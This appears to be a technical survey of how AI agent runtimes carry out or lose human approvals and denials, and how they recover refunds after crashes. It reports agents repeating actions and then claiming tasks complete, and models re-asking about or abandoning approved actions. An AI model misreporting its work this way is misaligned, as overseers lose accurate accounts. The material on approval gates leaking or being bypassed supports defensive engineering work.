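This would have prevented Agno's withdrawn transfer if the withdrawal had created a new version. Checking the conditions again would have caught the missing reserve. In the three n8n workflows that never tested the answer, the final step would not have acted, even though the diagram led to it. The fourth workflow shows why the worker should read the person's own answer rather than a status written by another step, which may be wrong.

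Whether a denial is obeyed can depend on where the check is made. Khan first tried to repair LangGraph's changed-answer fault by saving each answer under its own key. This had no effect, because LangGraph does not use the storage layer to choose between answers. The second repair acted when LangGraph loaded the checkpoint, hiding the old answer if the command named that checkpoint explicitly. With this repair, approvals and denials both took effect as given.

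A policy check that runs just before a tool does also needs a way to ask a person for a decision. The researchers added such a check to OpenCode, and it caught every edit they tested. But it could not prompt the operator, so it blocked edits that the policy left for a person to decide.

If the manager's denial arrives before step 4, the compare-and-set fails and the worker does not send the refund. A short gap still remains between the check and the payment, so a later denial may come too late, like the cancellations described earlier.

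## Approvals that are recorded and never carried out

Software can fail to carry out a manager's approval, just as it can fail to enforce a refusal. The manager approves the $150 refund and the company's database records the approval, but the customer never gets the money. The company may not notice until the customer complains, because no unauthorised payment appears in its accounts.

An approval can become orphaned at three points:

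- **Nobody sees the request.** The agent asks for permission to refund $150, but the question never reaches a manager's screen.
- **Nothing is waiting for the decision.** The manager clicks Approve, but the run that asked has gone, or no program receives the click.
- **The scheduler never acts on the approval.** The runtime has saved the yes, but the scheduler, the component that chooses which step runs next, never starts the refund.

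The customer can't tell these failures apart, but each needs a different fix. A reminder may help if the manager never saw the question, but it won't help if the manager already answered on Monday.

### Requests that nobody sees

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, posted a *Bug Report* saying that the agent had asked to run a command that needed approval, but no dialog appeared. The agent seemed stuck until the user sent it another message.

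In another thread on Cursor's forum, *ACP*, a user had connected a separate program to the agent. According to the reply, Cursor never sent the permission request to that program, so the program had no question to display. Cursor also reported the call as "completed" after rejecting it internally. A refund system with this fault would list a refund as complete when neither the manager nor the payment provider had been told about it. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

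When a schedule starts an agent at 3 a.m., there may be nobody to see its approval request, and Joshi points out that such a request waits forever. Joshi recommends that the runtime determine at the start of each turn whether a person is present. If not, it should immediately refuse any action that needs approval and tell the agent that nobody was there. This suits a coding agent that can try something else, but a refund can usually wait until morning, so it makes more sense to save the request and notify a manager.

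### Decisions with nothing to receive them

Longshore's *Human-in-the-Loop Is a Delivery Guarantee, Not a UI Feature* (2026) describes an approval system that signed each decision cryptographically and wrote it to a tamper-evident log. But the only component for receiving clicks was a stand-in written for tests, so a person could see the Allow and Deny buttons, but clicking them did nothing.

Longshore added a receiver for the messaging service Slack, and the system now posts a question only if the receiver is switched on. Each question carries a one-time code, and the receiver rejects clicks with an unknown or already used code. However, it keeps the open codes in memory and by default waits only five minutes. If the process crashes, the codes are lost and the receiver rejects any later click on the old message, which is safe but means the approval still has no effect.

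One mode of TanStack's AI library makes this trade. The server doesn't store unanswered questions and instead rebuilds them from the conversation history that the client sends back. The documentation warns that this mode can't recover after a restart.

A cleanup job can also delete the run. LangGraph keeps paused runs indefinitely by default, but LangChain's *Configure TTL* explains how a company can set a time limit. When the limit passes, the default strategy deletes the whole thread, including its checkpoints. LangChain mentions no exception for threads that are waiting for an answer. If the limit is 24 hours and the manager approves the refund on the third day, the run may no longer exist. The alternative strategy, `keep_latest`, keeps the latest checkpoint, which the paused refund needs, and deletes the older ones.

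### CrewAI's lost join

Deng and colleagues found approvals that got further than this. CrewAI had received and saved them but never carried out the work.

A CrewAI flow can run several branches at once and bring them together in a join, a step that starts only when every branch has finished. Suppose one branch checks the order, another asks the manager, and the join sends the refund. The failure would then happen as follows:

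1. The order check finishes. The scheduler notes that the join has one of its two inputs and is waiting for the other.
2. The other branch asks the manager, and the flow pauses.
3. The manager approves. CrewAI saves the approval and restores the flow.
4. The restored scheduler no longer has the note about the half-finished join. It doesn't return to the approved branch, so the refund never goes out.

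The approval, the customer's records and the result of the order check all survive. Only the data the scheduler uses to detect unfinished work is missing. The same thing happened after a pause at a router, a step that chooses which branch to run next.

Deng and colleagues tested whether CrewAI 1.15.37 carried out approved actions, using 42 proposed retail actions and varying how the flow started and where it paused. In 336 of the 672 approved runs, the action never happened. The action stayed blocked in all 672 denied runs, so testing only rejections would not have revealed the problem.

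The researchers then repaired a copy of CrewAI's code by restoring the join's bookkeeping and making the resumed flow work through the remaining parallel branches and routers. After the repair, all 672 approved actions took place. This shows that the fault lies in how CrewAI rebuilds its schedule, but because the researchers made both changes together, it doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

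The failure rate was exactly half, probably because of the mix of flows in the test. The test repeated the same 42 actions, so the rate is weak evidence of how often real companies lose approvals.

An idempotency key prevents the duplicate refunds that CrewAI's restarts can cause, but it can't help here because CrewAI never sends the first refund.

### Google ADK: two approvals in one reply

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can ask about several actions at once. Deng and colleagues used three retail tasks in which an agent proposed two order cancellations, and tried three ways of delivering the answers:

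| How the answers arrived | Approved both: runs that lost one cancellation |
|---|---:|
| One after the other | 0 of 9 |
| In parallel, as separate replies | 0 of 9 |
| In parallel, in one combined reply | 9 of 9 |

Each row covers three tasks with three models. In the failed runs, ADK had both requests and both approvals, but it sent only one cancellation to the tool. When the person approved one cancellation and denied the other, no approval went missing, so testing that case would not reveal the fault.

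The proposed calls and the decisions were the same each time, so ADK lost the approval while combining the answers. A runtime has to match each approval to its own call. If a manager approves refunds for two customers, for example, the runtime needs to know which refund each approval is for. Until Google fixes the problem, developers can send the answers separately.

Deng and colleagues also replayed saved proposals in LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and all the valid runs there completed.

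### The approvals that models left unfinished

The runtime can only execute a call that the model makes. In the paired tests mentioned near the start, three models left seven of 300 approved actions unfinished, for several reasons:

| Model | Completed | What happened in the other runs |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | Confused the address on the customer's profile with the one on the order; cancelled one order but asked again about another; reopened two approved address changes; disclosed a price difference and asked for confirmation |
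| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | Asked for further confirmation (two runs); lost track of an approved exchange that it was supposed to make later |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | None |

Asking again about a cancellation that the person has already approved can do real harm, because the order may ship while the agent waits.

A larger set of 3,300 approved runs gave a similar result, with 68 unfinished (2.1%). GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for six. Deng and colleagues chose tasks likely to cause trouble, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work.

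The models' failures were rare and scattered across tasks. The ADK runtime, however, lost an approval every time it received two in one reply, whichever model had proposed the actions, so a company can't fix that problem by switching models.

### Crashes during and after the wait

The wait for the manager's answer is one of the safer times for a crash. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan killed the process while it waited at the approval gate, on all three of the tested systems that save a paused run. The request survived every restart. The work before the gate ran only once, the action ran once after approval, and a duplicate answer had no effect. A company using such a system can restart its servers over the weekend without losing a request sent to the manager on Friday.

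DBOS, the durable-execution library, also passed this test. A new process took over the paused workflow and reused the saved result of the finished step. DBOS took roughly three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer, but the difference hardly matters if the manager has taken three days to answer.

The results were worse when the crash came later. Pydantic-graph 1.x, one of the three systems that kept their requests, resumed correctly if the process died between steps. But when the process died inside the second step, the library would not load its own saved file in any trial, so the run did not repeat the first step or finish the second.

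Suppose the approved refund is that second step. Refusing to continue has some merit, because the process may have died after the provider paid, and the error alerts an operator. But pydantic-graph also refuses when the crash came before the request left the company, so someone has to check with the provider and finish the refund by hand. Long steps are the most likely to be running when a process dies, and agents have many of them. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removed this way of saving runs.

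### Keeping a list of unfinished work

CrewAI's lost join shows why a runtime should save the work an approval calls for as well as the approval itself. The runtime could keep a list of obligations, with an entry for each approved refund that records the order, amount, decision version and idempotency key. Each entry should stay open until the provider confirms the refund or the manager withdraws the approval. After a crash, the runtime can resume each open entry, checking with the provider first if it may already have sent the request.

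Deng and colleagues built a ledger of this kind and compared it with the shop's own records. In the paired tests, it correctly marked 418 approved effects as complete and the other eight as pending. (There are eight missing effects in seven unfinished runs because a run could contain more than one.)

The researchers also showed the models a ledger of approved and completed actions. With it, each model completed all 150 approved runs. GPT-6.1-Sol had completed 142 on the same tasks without it. This is encouraging, but there were only 30 different tasks, and the improvement was not statistically significant when they compared the results task by task. A ledger in the prompt also wouldn't have helped with ADK, where the model had already proposed both cancellations and the runtime dropped one.

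Even a complete record doesn't ensure that the refund arrives. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a component called an adapter holds the credentials for the outside service and acts only if it finds a valid approval in a ledger. If the service fails after the approval is recorded, the adapter retries with an idempotency key computed from the approval record. A restarted adapter can compute the same key, so it can safely repeat the request as long as the service still recognises the key.

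### Deadlines and sweeps

A list of obligations doesn't help if the manager never answers. Four of the five harnesses in Joshi's comparison wait indefinitely. A deadline would end the wait, but the frameworks differ in who enforces it and what happens after it passes.

LangGraph leaves deadlines to the application. In the forum thread *Resume Interrupts Programmatically*, a developer asked how to continue a run if the user didn't reply. The answer was to set a timer outside LangGraph and have it resume the run with a default value.

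Agno's *Timeout* describes a built-in deadline, but there is no background timer. Agno checks the deadline only when a program next tries to continue the run, so an approval with a two-minute deadline can stay open for a month if no program does. The developer's own software therefore has to try to continue the run when the time runs out.

Other systems enforce time limits themselves. *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example for the workflow engine Temporal, includes a timeout in the workflow. LenserFight, a small agent project, runs a sweep, a scheduled job that closes old requests.

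| System | When the wait ends | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | When the application's own timer sends an answer | Depends on the answer |
| Agno | At the first attempt to continue after the deadline | Cancels the workflow by default; can instead skip the step or approve it |
| Temporal's example | When the workflow's timeout passes | Cancels the action |
| LenserFight | At the first sweep after the deadline, 24 hours by default | Abandons the run and records the time |

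Agno recommends automatic approval only when the action is low-risk and delays are harmful. Its example approves an email draft if nobody answers within five minutes. Refunds shouldn't use this option, because the system would approve every request while the manager was on holiday.

The length of the deadline matters too. Cloudflare's example for expense approvals waits seven days, which would be long enough for the manager who answers on the third day. LenserFight's default of 24 hours would expire before that manager answered.

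### When the answer and the deadline arrive together

The manager might click Approve in the same second that the deadline passes. According to the reply in the LangChain thread, handling this is up to the developer, and LangGraph follows "last-write wins" for the final state. That rule determines what the database shows afterwards, but both answers may already have resumed the run. The approval could send the refund while the timer's answer leads the agent to tell the customer there won't be one. As in Khan's tests with several simultaneous answers, the final state might then not show what had happened.

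A compare-and-set prevents this. The timer and the approve button can each change the request only if it is still "pending", so only one can succeed. If the request expires first, the manager should see that it has expired and be able to reopen it. LenserFight's sweep locks each row while it works and skips requests already settled, so two sweeps running at once can't process the same request twice.

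Temporal's example also guards against late clicks by accepting a decision only if its identifier matches the pending request.

### Expired is not denied

An expiry, like a stop, needs to be recorded separately from denials so that the agent can tell the customer the refund is still awaiting a decision.

Some systems record denials and missing answers separately, but Longshore's receiver treats a missing answer as a denial and stores it as the same type of record. The log includes the reason, but later parts of the system handle both cases alike. This reliably stops the action, but a count of denials would also include requests nobody had read.

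El Bruno (2026), in *What happens when nobody approves the agent*, shows another consequence in a sample program for Microsoft Agent Framework. The program requests approval up to five times, waiting five seconds for each answer, and then denies the action with a message that the denial was automatic. After any denial, it also denies every later request that arises from the same user prompt, which prevents a model from repeating requests until somebody gives in. But an unanswered request also counts as a denial, so if a manager misses a question about a refund, the program will deny a harmless address change requested a minute later from the same prompt.

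The times are short because they are for a demonstration. For a refund, the runtime could remind the manager after one day and ask a colleague after two. Joshi suggests a single reminder with no deadline, which avoids answering on anyone's behalf but can still leave the run waiting forever. The reminders, like duplicate emails, should all link to the same saved request.

### Checking again before using a late approval

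Conditions can change after an approval, as Agno's transfers showed, so the runtime has to check the order again before it acts on a late approval.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the adapter checks that the action matches what the reviewer approved, that the run passed through the required approval step, and that the reviewer decided under the right version of the company's policy. If the approval is missing or invalid, the adapter blocks the action, and the system can ask for a new review. The new review matters for late approvals because, if the adapter only blocked the refund, the refund would again be approved but not carried out.

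However, the adapter uses the policy version that was in force when the transaction began. Suppose the transaction begins on the first day and the company lowers its refund limit from $200 to $100 on the second. The $150 refund would still pass. Checking the approved document also doesn't show whether somebody has already paid the customer. A refund system would have to check the current limit and look up the order again. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on made-up workflow plans and past records of code review, translation and writing assistance, so its performance with live approvals is unknown.

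When a check fails, the manager should see what has changed, for example "A colleague refunded $50 of this order yesterday. Refund the remaining $100?" The runtime should close the old $150 approval and link it to the new question. Otherwise the $150 refund would stay on the list of unfinished work, and the next sweep or restart might try to pay it.

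## A refund whose confirmation is lost

A crash is hardest to handle just after the runtime has sent the refund, because the money may already have moved. Suppose a support employee requests the $150 refund and the manager approves it. At 10:00 a worker sends it to the payment provider, then crashes before a confirmation arrives. At 10:05 the employee changes jobs and loses the right to issue refunds. At 10:10 a new worker loads the checkpoint and finds an approved refund with no recorded outcome.

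Marla and Bhatnagar, whose *Permission to Retry* begins with a refund like this, separate three questions that the new worker has to answer:

- May it send a new request?
- Can the old request still take effect?
- Does it have evidence that allows the company to close the case?

The worker isn't allowed to send a new request, but it can still look for the old one if the company separates permission to read from permission to pay. Some providers already partly separate the two. According to *API idempotency*, from the payment company Adyen, a credential with reduced access can still retrieve past responses if its user has the old idempotency keys. Adyen lists this as a security concern, but it would let the new worker find out what happened to the old request.

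### Testing recovery against a hidden ledger

Marla and Bhatnagar tested how well different recovery policies handle such cases. They wrote 14 schedules, each of which fixes when the process stops and what changes before it restarts. In some, the approval expires before the worker sends anything. In others, the confirmation disappears, the payment arrives late, or the provider has stopped recognising the key. They ran every schedule with three kinds of provider:

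- One ignores repeats that carry the same key, for a limited time.
- One answers questions about past requests but carries out every request it receives.
- One reveals nothing after its immediate reply.

This makes 42 combinations. The researchers tested each one with four recovery policies on two host systems, LangGraph and Temporal, for a total of 336 runs, which they call histories. They raised an exception and started a new process on LangGraph, and killed the worker on Temporal. A script supplied the proposals and approvals, so no language model affected the results.

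A ledger hidden from the worker recorded every payment. To pass, a history had to contain at most one refund, no new request without current permission, and no claim of success without evidence. A correct denial or an honest report that the outcome was unknown could pass.

The four policies work as follows:

- **Cached retry** sends the refund again with a new key, relying on the permission it checked before the crash.
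- **Revalidation** checks the permission again. If it still holds, the worker sends the refund with a new key. Otherwise it records the outcome as unknown.
- **Stable-key retry** sends the refund again with the original key.
- **Ledger reconciliation** never sends the refund again. It looks for the old one and closes the case if it finds it, or records the outcome as unknown.

The results were the same on both hosts:

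| Policy | Passed, of 42 | Completed correctly | Denied correctly | Left unknown | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cached retry | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Revalidation | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable-key retry | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| Ledger reconciliation | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

The policies differed only in the 12 histories where the worker restarted after sending a refund but before receiving confirmation. Cached retry paid twice in all 12 and reported success each time. Revalidation prevented the second payment in six of them because the permission was no longer valid. In the other six, the worker still had permission and sent a second refund, since a valid permission doesn't show whether the customer has already been paid.

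Stable-key retry passed only one more history than cached retry. The key could prevent a second payment only with the provider that ignores repeats, and only while that provider still recognised the key. Nine histories therefore ended in a double payment. In two of the other three, the customer received one refund, but the worker had sent the repeat request after losing permission.

People could reasonably disagree about those two. A repeat with the original key can't pay more than the manager approved, but if the first request never arrived, the repeat pays the customer after the company has withdrawn permission. Marla and Bhatnagar require current permission for every repeat. They acknowledge that other systems let a worker deliver a refund again under the permission it already had, and that those systems should be judged by their own rules.

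### What an empty lookup leaves open

Ledger reconciliation settled six of the 12 difficult histories by finding the old refund. When a lookup finds nothing, the refund may still have been made. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations that can produce an empty result: the original request may have failed for good, it may still be running, or it may have succeeded without yet appearing in the records.

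Applied to the refund, their scoring gives the following totals for the customer:

| What the worker does after an empty lookup | First request failed for good | First request still running | Paid but not yet visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sends again with the original key | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Sends again with another key | $150 | $300 | $300 |
| Waits or reports the outcome as unknown | $0 | $150 | $150 |
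| Closes the case as paid | $0 | $150 | $150 |

The first row assumes that the provider still recognises the key. The last row looks the same as the row above it, but if the customer has received nothing, nobody has a reason to investigate once the case is closed.

Payment companies document delays of this kind. Stripe's *Search charges* warns developers not to rely on search immediately after a change, because new data normally takes less than a minute to appear but can be up to an hour late during an outage. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, lists in the newer version of its interface can also lag by default, while the main lists in the older version are immediately up to date. If a payment is missing from an up-to-date list, it has not been recorded, but the request for it may still be on its way.

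Liu and colleagues therefore consider a retry justified in only two cases. Either the key protects it, or every situation that fits the evidence is one where the first request has ended without an effect. Adding the current permission that Marla and Bhatnagar require gives this rule:

send again only if P and (K or N)

P means the worker has permission now, K means the provider will recognise the original key, and N means the first request has certainly ended without paying. An empty lookup does not establish any of these. For the refund at 10:10, P is false, so the worker can only look for evidence.

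### Six outcomes that stay unknown

The best policy left six outcomes unknown on each host. In three, the confirmation was lost and the provider offers no way to look up a refund. The other three involved late payments, one with each kind of provider. The refund was still on its way when the worker checked, so even a provider that supports lookups could return an empty result.

In these cases the worker keeps the approval's allowance reserved. Nobody can use the same approval for another $150, and the first refund can still arrive without taking the total over the limit. A person then has to find out what happened. (Whether to block or continue in the meantime is the subject of a later section.)

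Even with the provider that reveals nothing, the new worker could close the case if the confirmation had reached the first worker and the host or application had saved it before the crash. A runtime should therefore save the provider's reply as soon as it arrives, before updating the order or writing to the customer.

Marla and Bhatnagar found the same pattern in six recovery tests on components of InfinityOS, their own company's product. The components never sent a refund twice, and they closed five of the six cases. In the case that stayed open, the confirmation was lost and the provider didn't disclose whether the refund had gone through.

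The perfect score of 42 needs some caution, because a policy that never resends a request could not leave a customer unpaid in this test. Cached retry paid twice in all 12 difficult histories, so the first refund must have eventually taken effect in each one. In real use, a request can be lost for good. Ledger reconciliation would then leave the refund's status unknown, even when repeating the request with the original key would have been safe.

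The researchers also wrote the policies, the simulated providers and the checker. Both hosts ran the same application code, so their matching results are unsurprising. The histories covered one scripted refund, with no competing workers and no crash in the middle of a database transaction. They show how each policy fails but don't measure how often real companies lose money.

### When the model calls the tool again

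In those tests a program controlled retries, but in many agents the language model does. When a refund call times out or returns an error, the model treats the refund as failed and calls the tool again. The customer can then receive two payments, even if the manager's approval was saved correctly and the process never crashed.

Li measured this with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, sending emails and deploying software. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models. Li introduced 12 kinds of fault and counted effects in a hidden ledger. The table shows how often the models duplicated an action in the main experiment:

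| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---:|---:|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | Not reported together |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | Not reported together |

The frontier models did well in the first case because they usually checked the records before trying again. Checking failed when the request was late. In that case, duplicate rates among the six models ranged from 25% for GPT-6-Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivers a request twice, the model receives only a success message and nothing prompts it to check, so only a key sent with the first request can help.

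Some agents waited before checking, but usually not long enough. Suppose an email leaves the mail server 90 seconds after the agent sends it and takes another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. An agent that checks after the documented two minutes won't find the email and will send it again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request created a duplicate.

The frontier models duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with 28% when the records were up to date and 31% when the records lagged. Without records to consult, they usually asked a person. In LIMBO that person could see exactly what had happened, which a real support manager often can't.

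The models rarely detected their own mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A manager reading such a report would have no reason to look for a second refund.

Li's instructions also told the agents to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates after a late request rose from 58% to 71%. For faults that an immediate check could resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%. Ordinary instructions seldom include this reminder, so the main results may understate how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

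### What checking before a retry achieves

The runtime can check the records instead of leaving this to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a small program that does this. When an error leaves the outcome unclear, the program looks for the intended result and repeats the action only if that result is missing. It also sends an idempotency key with each attempt.

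They used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulated environment. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. There were 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, method and fault level. These are the shares of runs with duplicates:

| Task and fault level | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
|---|---:|---:|
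| Activate customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

The comparison is biased in favour of checking, because the researchers instructed the other agent to retry without looking and to leave out the keys. Its duplicates don't show what the model would have done without those instructions.

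A smaller test measured the effects of checking and retrying separately. Agents that retried without checking produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. The rate was about 28% for agents that checked and then retried if necessary, and about 20% for agents that checked but never retried, which also finished the most tasks. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from checking, and that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

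The gain nearly disappears with stronger models. Li built a similar check into LIMBO, and Claude Opus 5.5 performed every action exactly once in 77% of runs both with and without it. The model was already checking, and neither it nor the program could detect a request that was still in transit.

Promising the model a check can increase duplicates. When a fuller version of Li's program also told the model that it would verify the outcome before any retry, GPT-6-Sol asked a person for help less often, and its duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%. Automatic retries hidden from the model also reduced the share of runs without duplicates or omissions from 72% to 50%. If a runtime can't use a key to prevent a duplicate refund, it should report that the outcome is uncertain and not retry.

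Waiting longer before checking works if somebody knows how late a request can be. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised exactly-once success to 99%. When Li varied the delay from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised it to only 84%, and the average task took about 50 minutes. When every action had a key and a program attached the keys, the success rate was 94% and the average task took a minute and a half.

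### Why partial refunds are more dangerous

LIMBO's refund tool can only refund a whole charge. If an agent repeats the call, the service rejects it because nothing is left to return. Li's duplicates therefore came from other actions, such as posts and emails.

Refunds are often partial. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes a merchant who means to refund $25 for one of four items in a $100 order but sends the request twice, so the customer receives $50. Stripe's *Create a refund* also allows several partial refunds, up to the amount of the original charge. Our customer can therefore receive a second $150 only if the order cost at least $300. A team that tests recovery only with full refunds may never see this fault.

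Wix lets a refund request include the amount already refunded and, as in a compare-and-set, rejects the request if that amount is no longer correct. For our refund, the worker would send "$150, with $0 refunded so far". If two copies are sent, the first to arrive changes the total to $150 and the other fails, even if the one sent first arrives late.

The new worker has to reuse the saved value of $0. If it instead looks up the current total and finds $150, it could send "$150, with $150 refunded so far", and nothing in that request would make the service reject the second payment.

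### Making a key that survives a retry

When every action in LIMBO accepted a key, the few remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request created a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did. In two other retries, the model changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both created a duplicate.

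Models can also choose the wrong key when they see more than one. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to recover from a timeout and showed it both the original key and an invalid one. The model used the original in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it chose the invalid key 11 times and left 19 decisions unresolved. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly. The tests covered only four software tasks and one decision at a time. A company can avoid the problem by never showing keys to the model.

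The runtime itself should therefore attach the saved key to every attempt. If the model calls the tool again after an error, and the order and amount match the approved refund, the runtime should reuse that key. Any other refund needs a new approval and a new key.

Computing the key again after a crash is risky, because some of its ingredients may have changed. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give this formula:

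key = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

If the time period were an hour, a refund sent at 10:59 would get a different key if the key were recomputed at 11:01. The key would also change if a replacement worker had a different agent identifier or if the model rewrote a note in the refund's contents. The program passes the same key to every attempt within a call, so these problems can arise only when a new process has to recompute the key.

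Like a restarted LangGraph node, a program that recovers by rerunning from the start and reusing logged results can generate a different random key. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* tells developers to create the key in its own logged step, so that the restarted program reuses the original key.

The runtime must save the rest of the request too, since a repeat has to match the original, as Stripe's *Idempotent requests* also requires. If the model has changed the amount, the worker shouldn't make a new key, because the original refund may still go through.

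### When the provider deletes the key

Providers keep keys for different lengths of time:

| Service | How long a key works |
|---|---|
| Stripe, API v1 | At least 24 hours |
| Stripe, API v2 | 30 days |
| Adyen | At least 7 days |
| PayPal | Depends on the API; some don't support keys |

A retry can pay a refund twice even within these periods. Adyen does not check for repeated keys across its regional services, so a worker that switches region after an outage could pay twice within the seven days. If its store of keys is unavailable for long, Adyen suggests sending requests without a key as one option. That may be acceptable for a new payment but is a poor choice for a refund that may already have gone through. PayPal warns that it duplicates a repeated request if the sender leaves out the key.

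The runtime should save the time of the first attempt beside the key, because the provider's time limit runs from that attempt. Stripe advises retrying an unresolved API v1 request only during the first 24 hours. After that, the developer should not retry with the old key or a new one, since either could start a second refund.

Even within that period, repeating the request may not reveal whether the refund went through. If the first request ended in a server error, Stripe's API v1 keeps returning that saved error, even if Stripe later repairs the failed operation and completes the refund. API v2 instead tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated result.

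An error reporting a duplicate request can also arrive before the first request has finished. Stripe can return a conflict while the first request is still running, and Adyen uses one error code for requests "already processed or in progress". AWS suggests treating a duplicate error as a success because the first attempt has usually gone through, but for a refund, the worker should wait for the actual result before telling the customer that the money is coming.

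Once the key is too old to use, someone has to use other evidence to reconcile the refund. Stripe recommends including the company's own identifier in the request so the company can later match the refund to its records. Stripe also sends notifications called webhooks, which may report a refund even if the original reply never arrived. The developer can also look up the refund and inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard. If the refund's status is still unclear, Stripe advises contacting its support team before retrying the payment.

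## Temporal: what a workflow engine fixes and what it leaves

A company can avoid some of these recoveries by running its agent on a workflow engine, software that tracks a long job from start to finish. Temporal, an open-source workflow engine, uses durable execution, which means it logs every completed step and reuses the logged results after a crash.

### The refund as a Temporal workflow

A Temporal program has two main kinds of function. A workflow decides what happens and in what order. An activity does anything that involves the outside world, such as calling a language model, sending an email or paying a refund. Leaving out some details, the refund workflow could look like this:

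```python
async def refund_workflow(self, complaint):
    refund = await activity(propose_refund, complaint)
    await activity(email_manager, refund)
    await wait_until(self.decision_arrived, days=7)
    if self.decision == "approve":
        await activity(send_refund, refund)
```

The company's own processes, called workers, run this code, and a separate server, the Temporal Service, keeps the records. As Temporal explains, a workflow sends the service a command to schedule an activity rather than carrying it out directly. The service then writes an event to a permanent log called the event history, and adds another event with the result when the activity finishes.

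The manager's decision arrives as a signal, a message that another program sends to a running workflow. The seven-day limit is a timer that the service stores, so it keeps counting even if every worker is down.

### Three days with a dead worker

Suppose the complaint arrives on Monday, the worker dies on Tuesday, and the manager answers on Thursday.

| Day | What happens | What the event history gains |
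|---|---|---|
| Monday | The workflow starts | The complaint |
| Monday | The model proposes a $150 refund | The proposal, as the activity's result |
| Monday | The manager gets an email | A second completed activity |
| Monday | The wait begins | A seven-day timer |
| Tuesday | The worker dies | Nothing |
| Thursday | The manager clicks Approve | A signal with the decision |

If a worker crashes during the wait for approval, it does no damage because the worker has nothing to do then. According to Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide on Temporal's website, the worker hands the workflow back to the service when the wait begins, whether the wait lasts five seconds or five months. The workflow's history also stays far below the limit of 51,200 events. Phillip estimates that an approval with reminders and an escalation adds 40 to 80.

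The signal is safe in the history even if no worker is running on Thursday. When a new worker starts, it rebuilds the workflow by replay, which Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes step by step. For the refund, replay works as follows:

1. The worker fetches the history and runs the workflow code from the first line, with the original complaint.
2. The code asks for `propose_refund`. The worker finds this activity in the history and returns the saved proposal without calling the model.
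3. The code asks for `email_manager`. The worker finds this too, so the manager gets no second email.
4. The code reaches the wait. The worker passes it the signal from the history, and the wait ends.
5. The code asks for `send_refund`. The history has no such activity, so the worker sends a real command, and the refund goes out.

LangGraph also restarts a paused node from its first line, but it repeats any work before the question. Temporal reuses the result of each finished activity instead of running it again. This matters especially for the model call, because a second call might propose $180, which the manager never approved.

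Replay protects only activities. If a developer calls the payment provider directly from the workflow code, every replay calls it again. Phillip therefore tells developers never to make network calls from workflow code.

### The Temporal tests

Khan ran four of the tests from *Stop Means Stop* on a local Temporal server, using Temporal's Python library. Khan switched off automatic retries so they couldn't cause a duplicate.

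| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| An effect finishes before the wait, and a new worker replays the whole history | The effect happens once |
| An activity runs in parallel with the wait | The effect happens before the decision, and a denial can't prevent it |
| The caller cancels an activity that sends no heartbeats | The effect happens after the caller learns of the cancellation |
| An activity runs past its deadline | The effect happens after the caller learns of the timeout |

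The parallel activity behaved as it had in the agent frameworks, but in Temporal this does not contradict the documentation, which, Khan points out, never implies that waiting for a signal in one branch pauses the others. Temporal also documents the behaviour seen in the last two tests.

A Temporal developer can avoid the parallel leak by putting the email to the customer after the wait for approval, because the lines of a workflow run in order unless the developer starts several activities together. But an agent's workflow may start all the tool calls from one model turn together, and then the email needs its own gate, as it would in LangGraph.

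A heartbeat is a short message from a running activity to the service. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* explains that the service's reply can carry a cancellation. When Khan added heartbeats to the cancelled activity, the activity stopped and had no effect. Heartbeats work well for a job that processes a thousand files, but a refund is usually one quick call to the payment provider, and Temporal lists quick calls among the jobs that don't suit heartbeats. By default, workers may also delay heartbeats by up to a minute. A heartbeat also can't recall a request that has already reached the provider.

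Deadlines have a similar limit. Suppose an activity has 60 seconds to send the refund, and the provider takes 70 seconds to answer:

1. After 60 seconds, the service records a timeout and schedules another attempt, but it doesn't stop the first.
2. A second worker sends the refund again while the first is still waiting.
3. After 70 seconds, the provider confirms the first refund. If the first worker is still running the activity and reports this, the service discards the report because it came too late.

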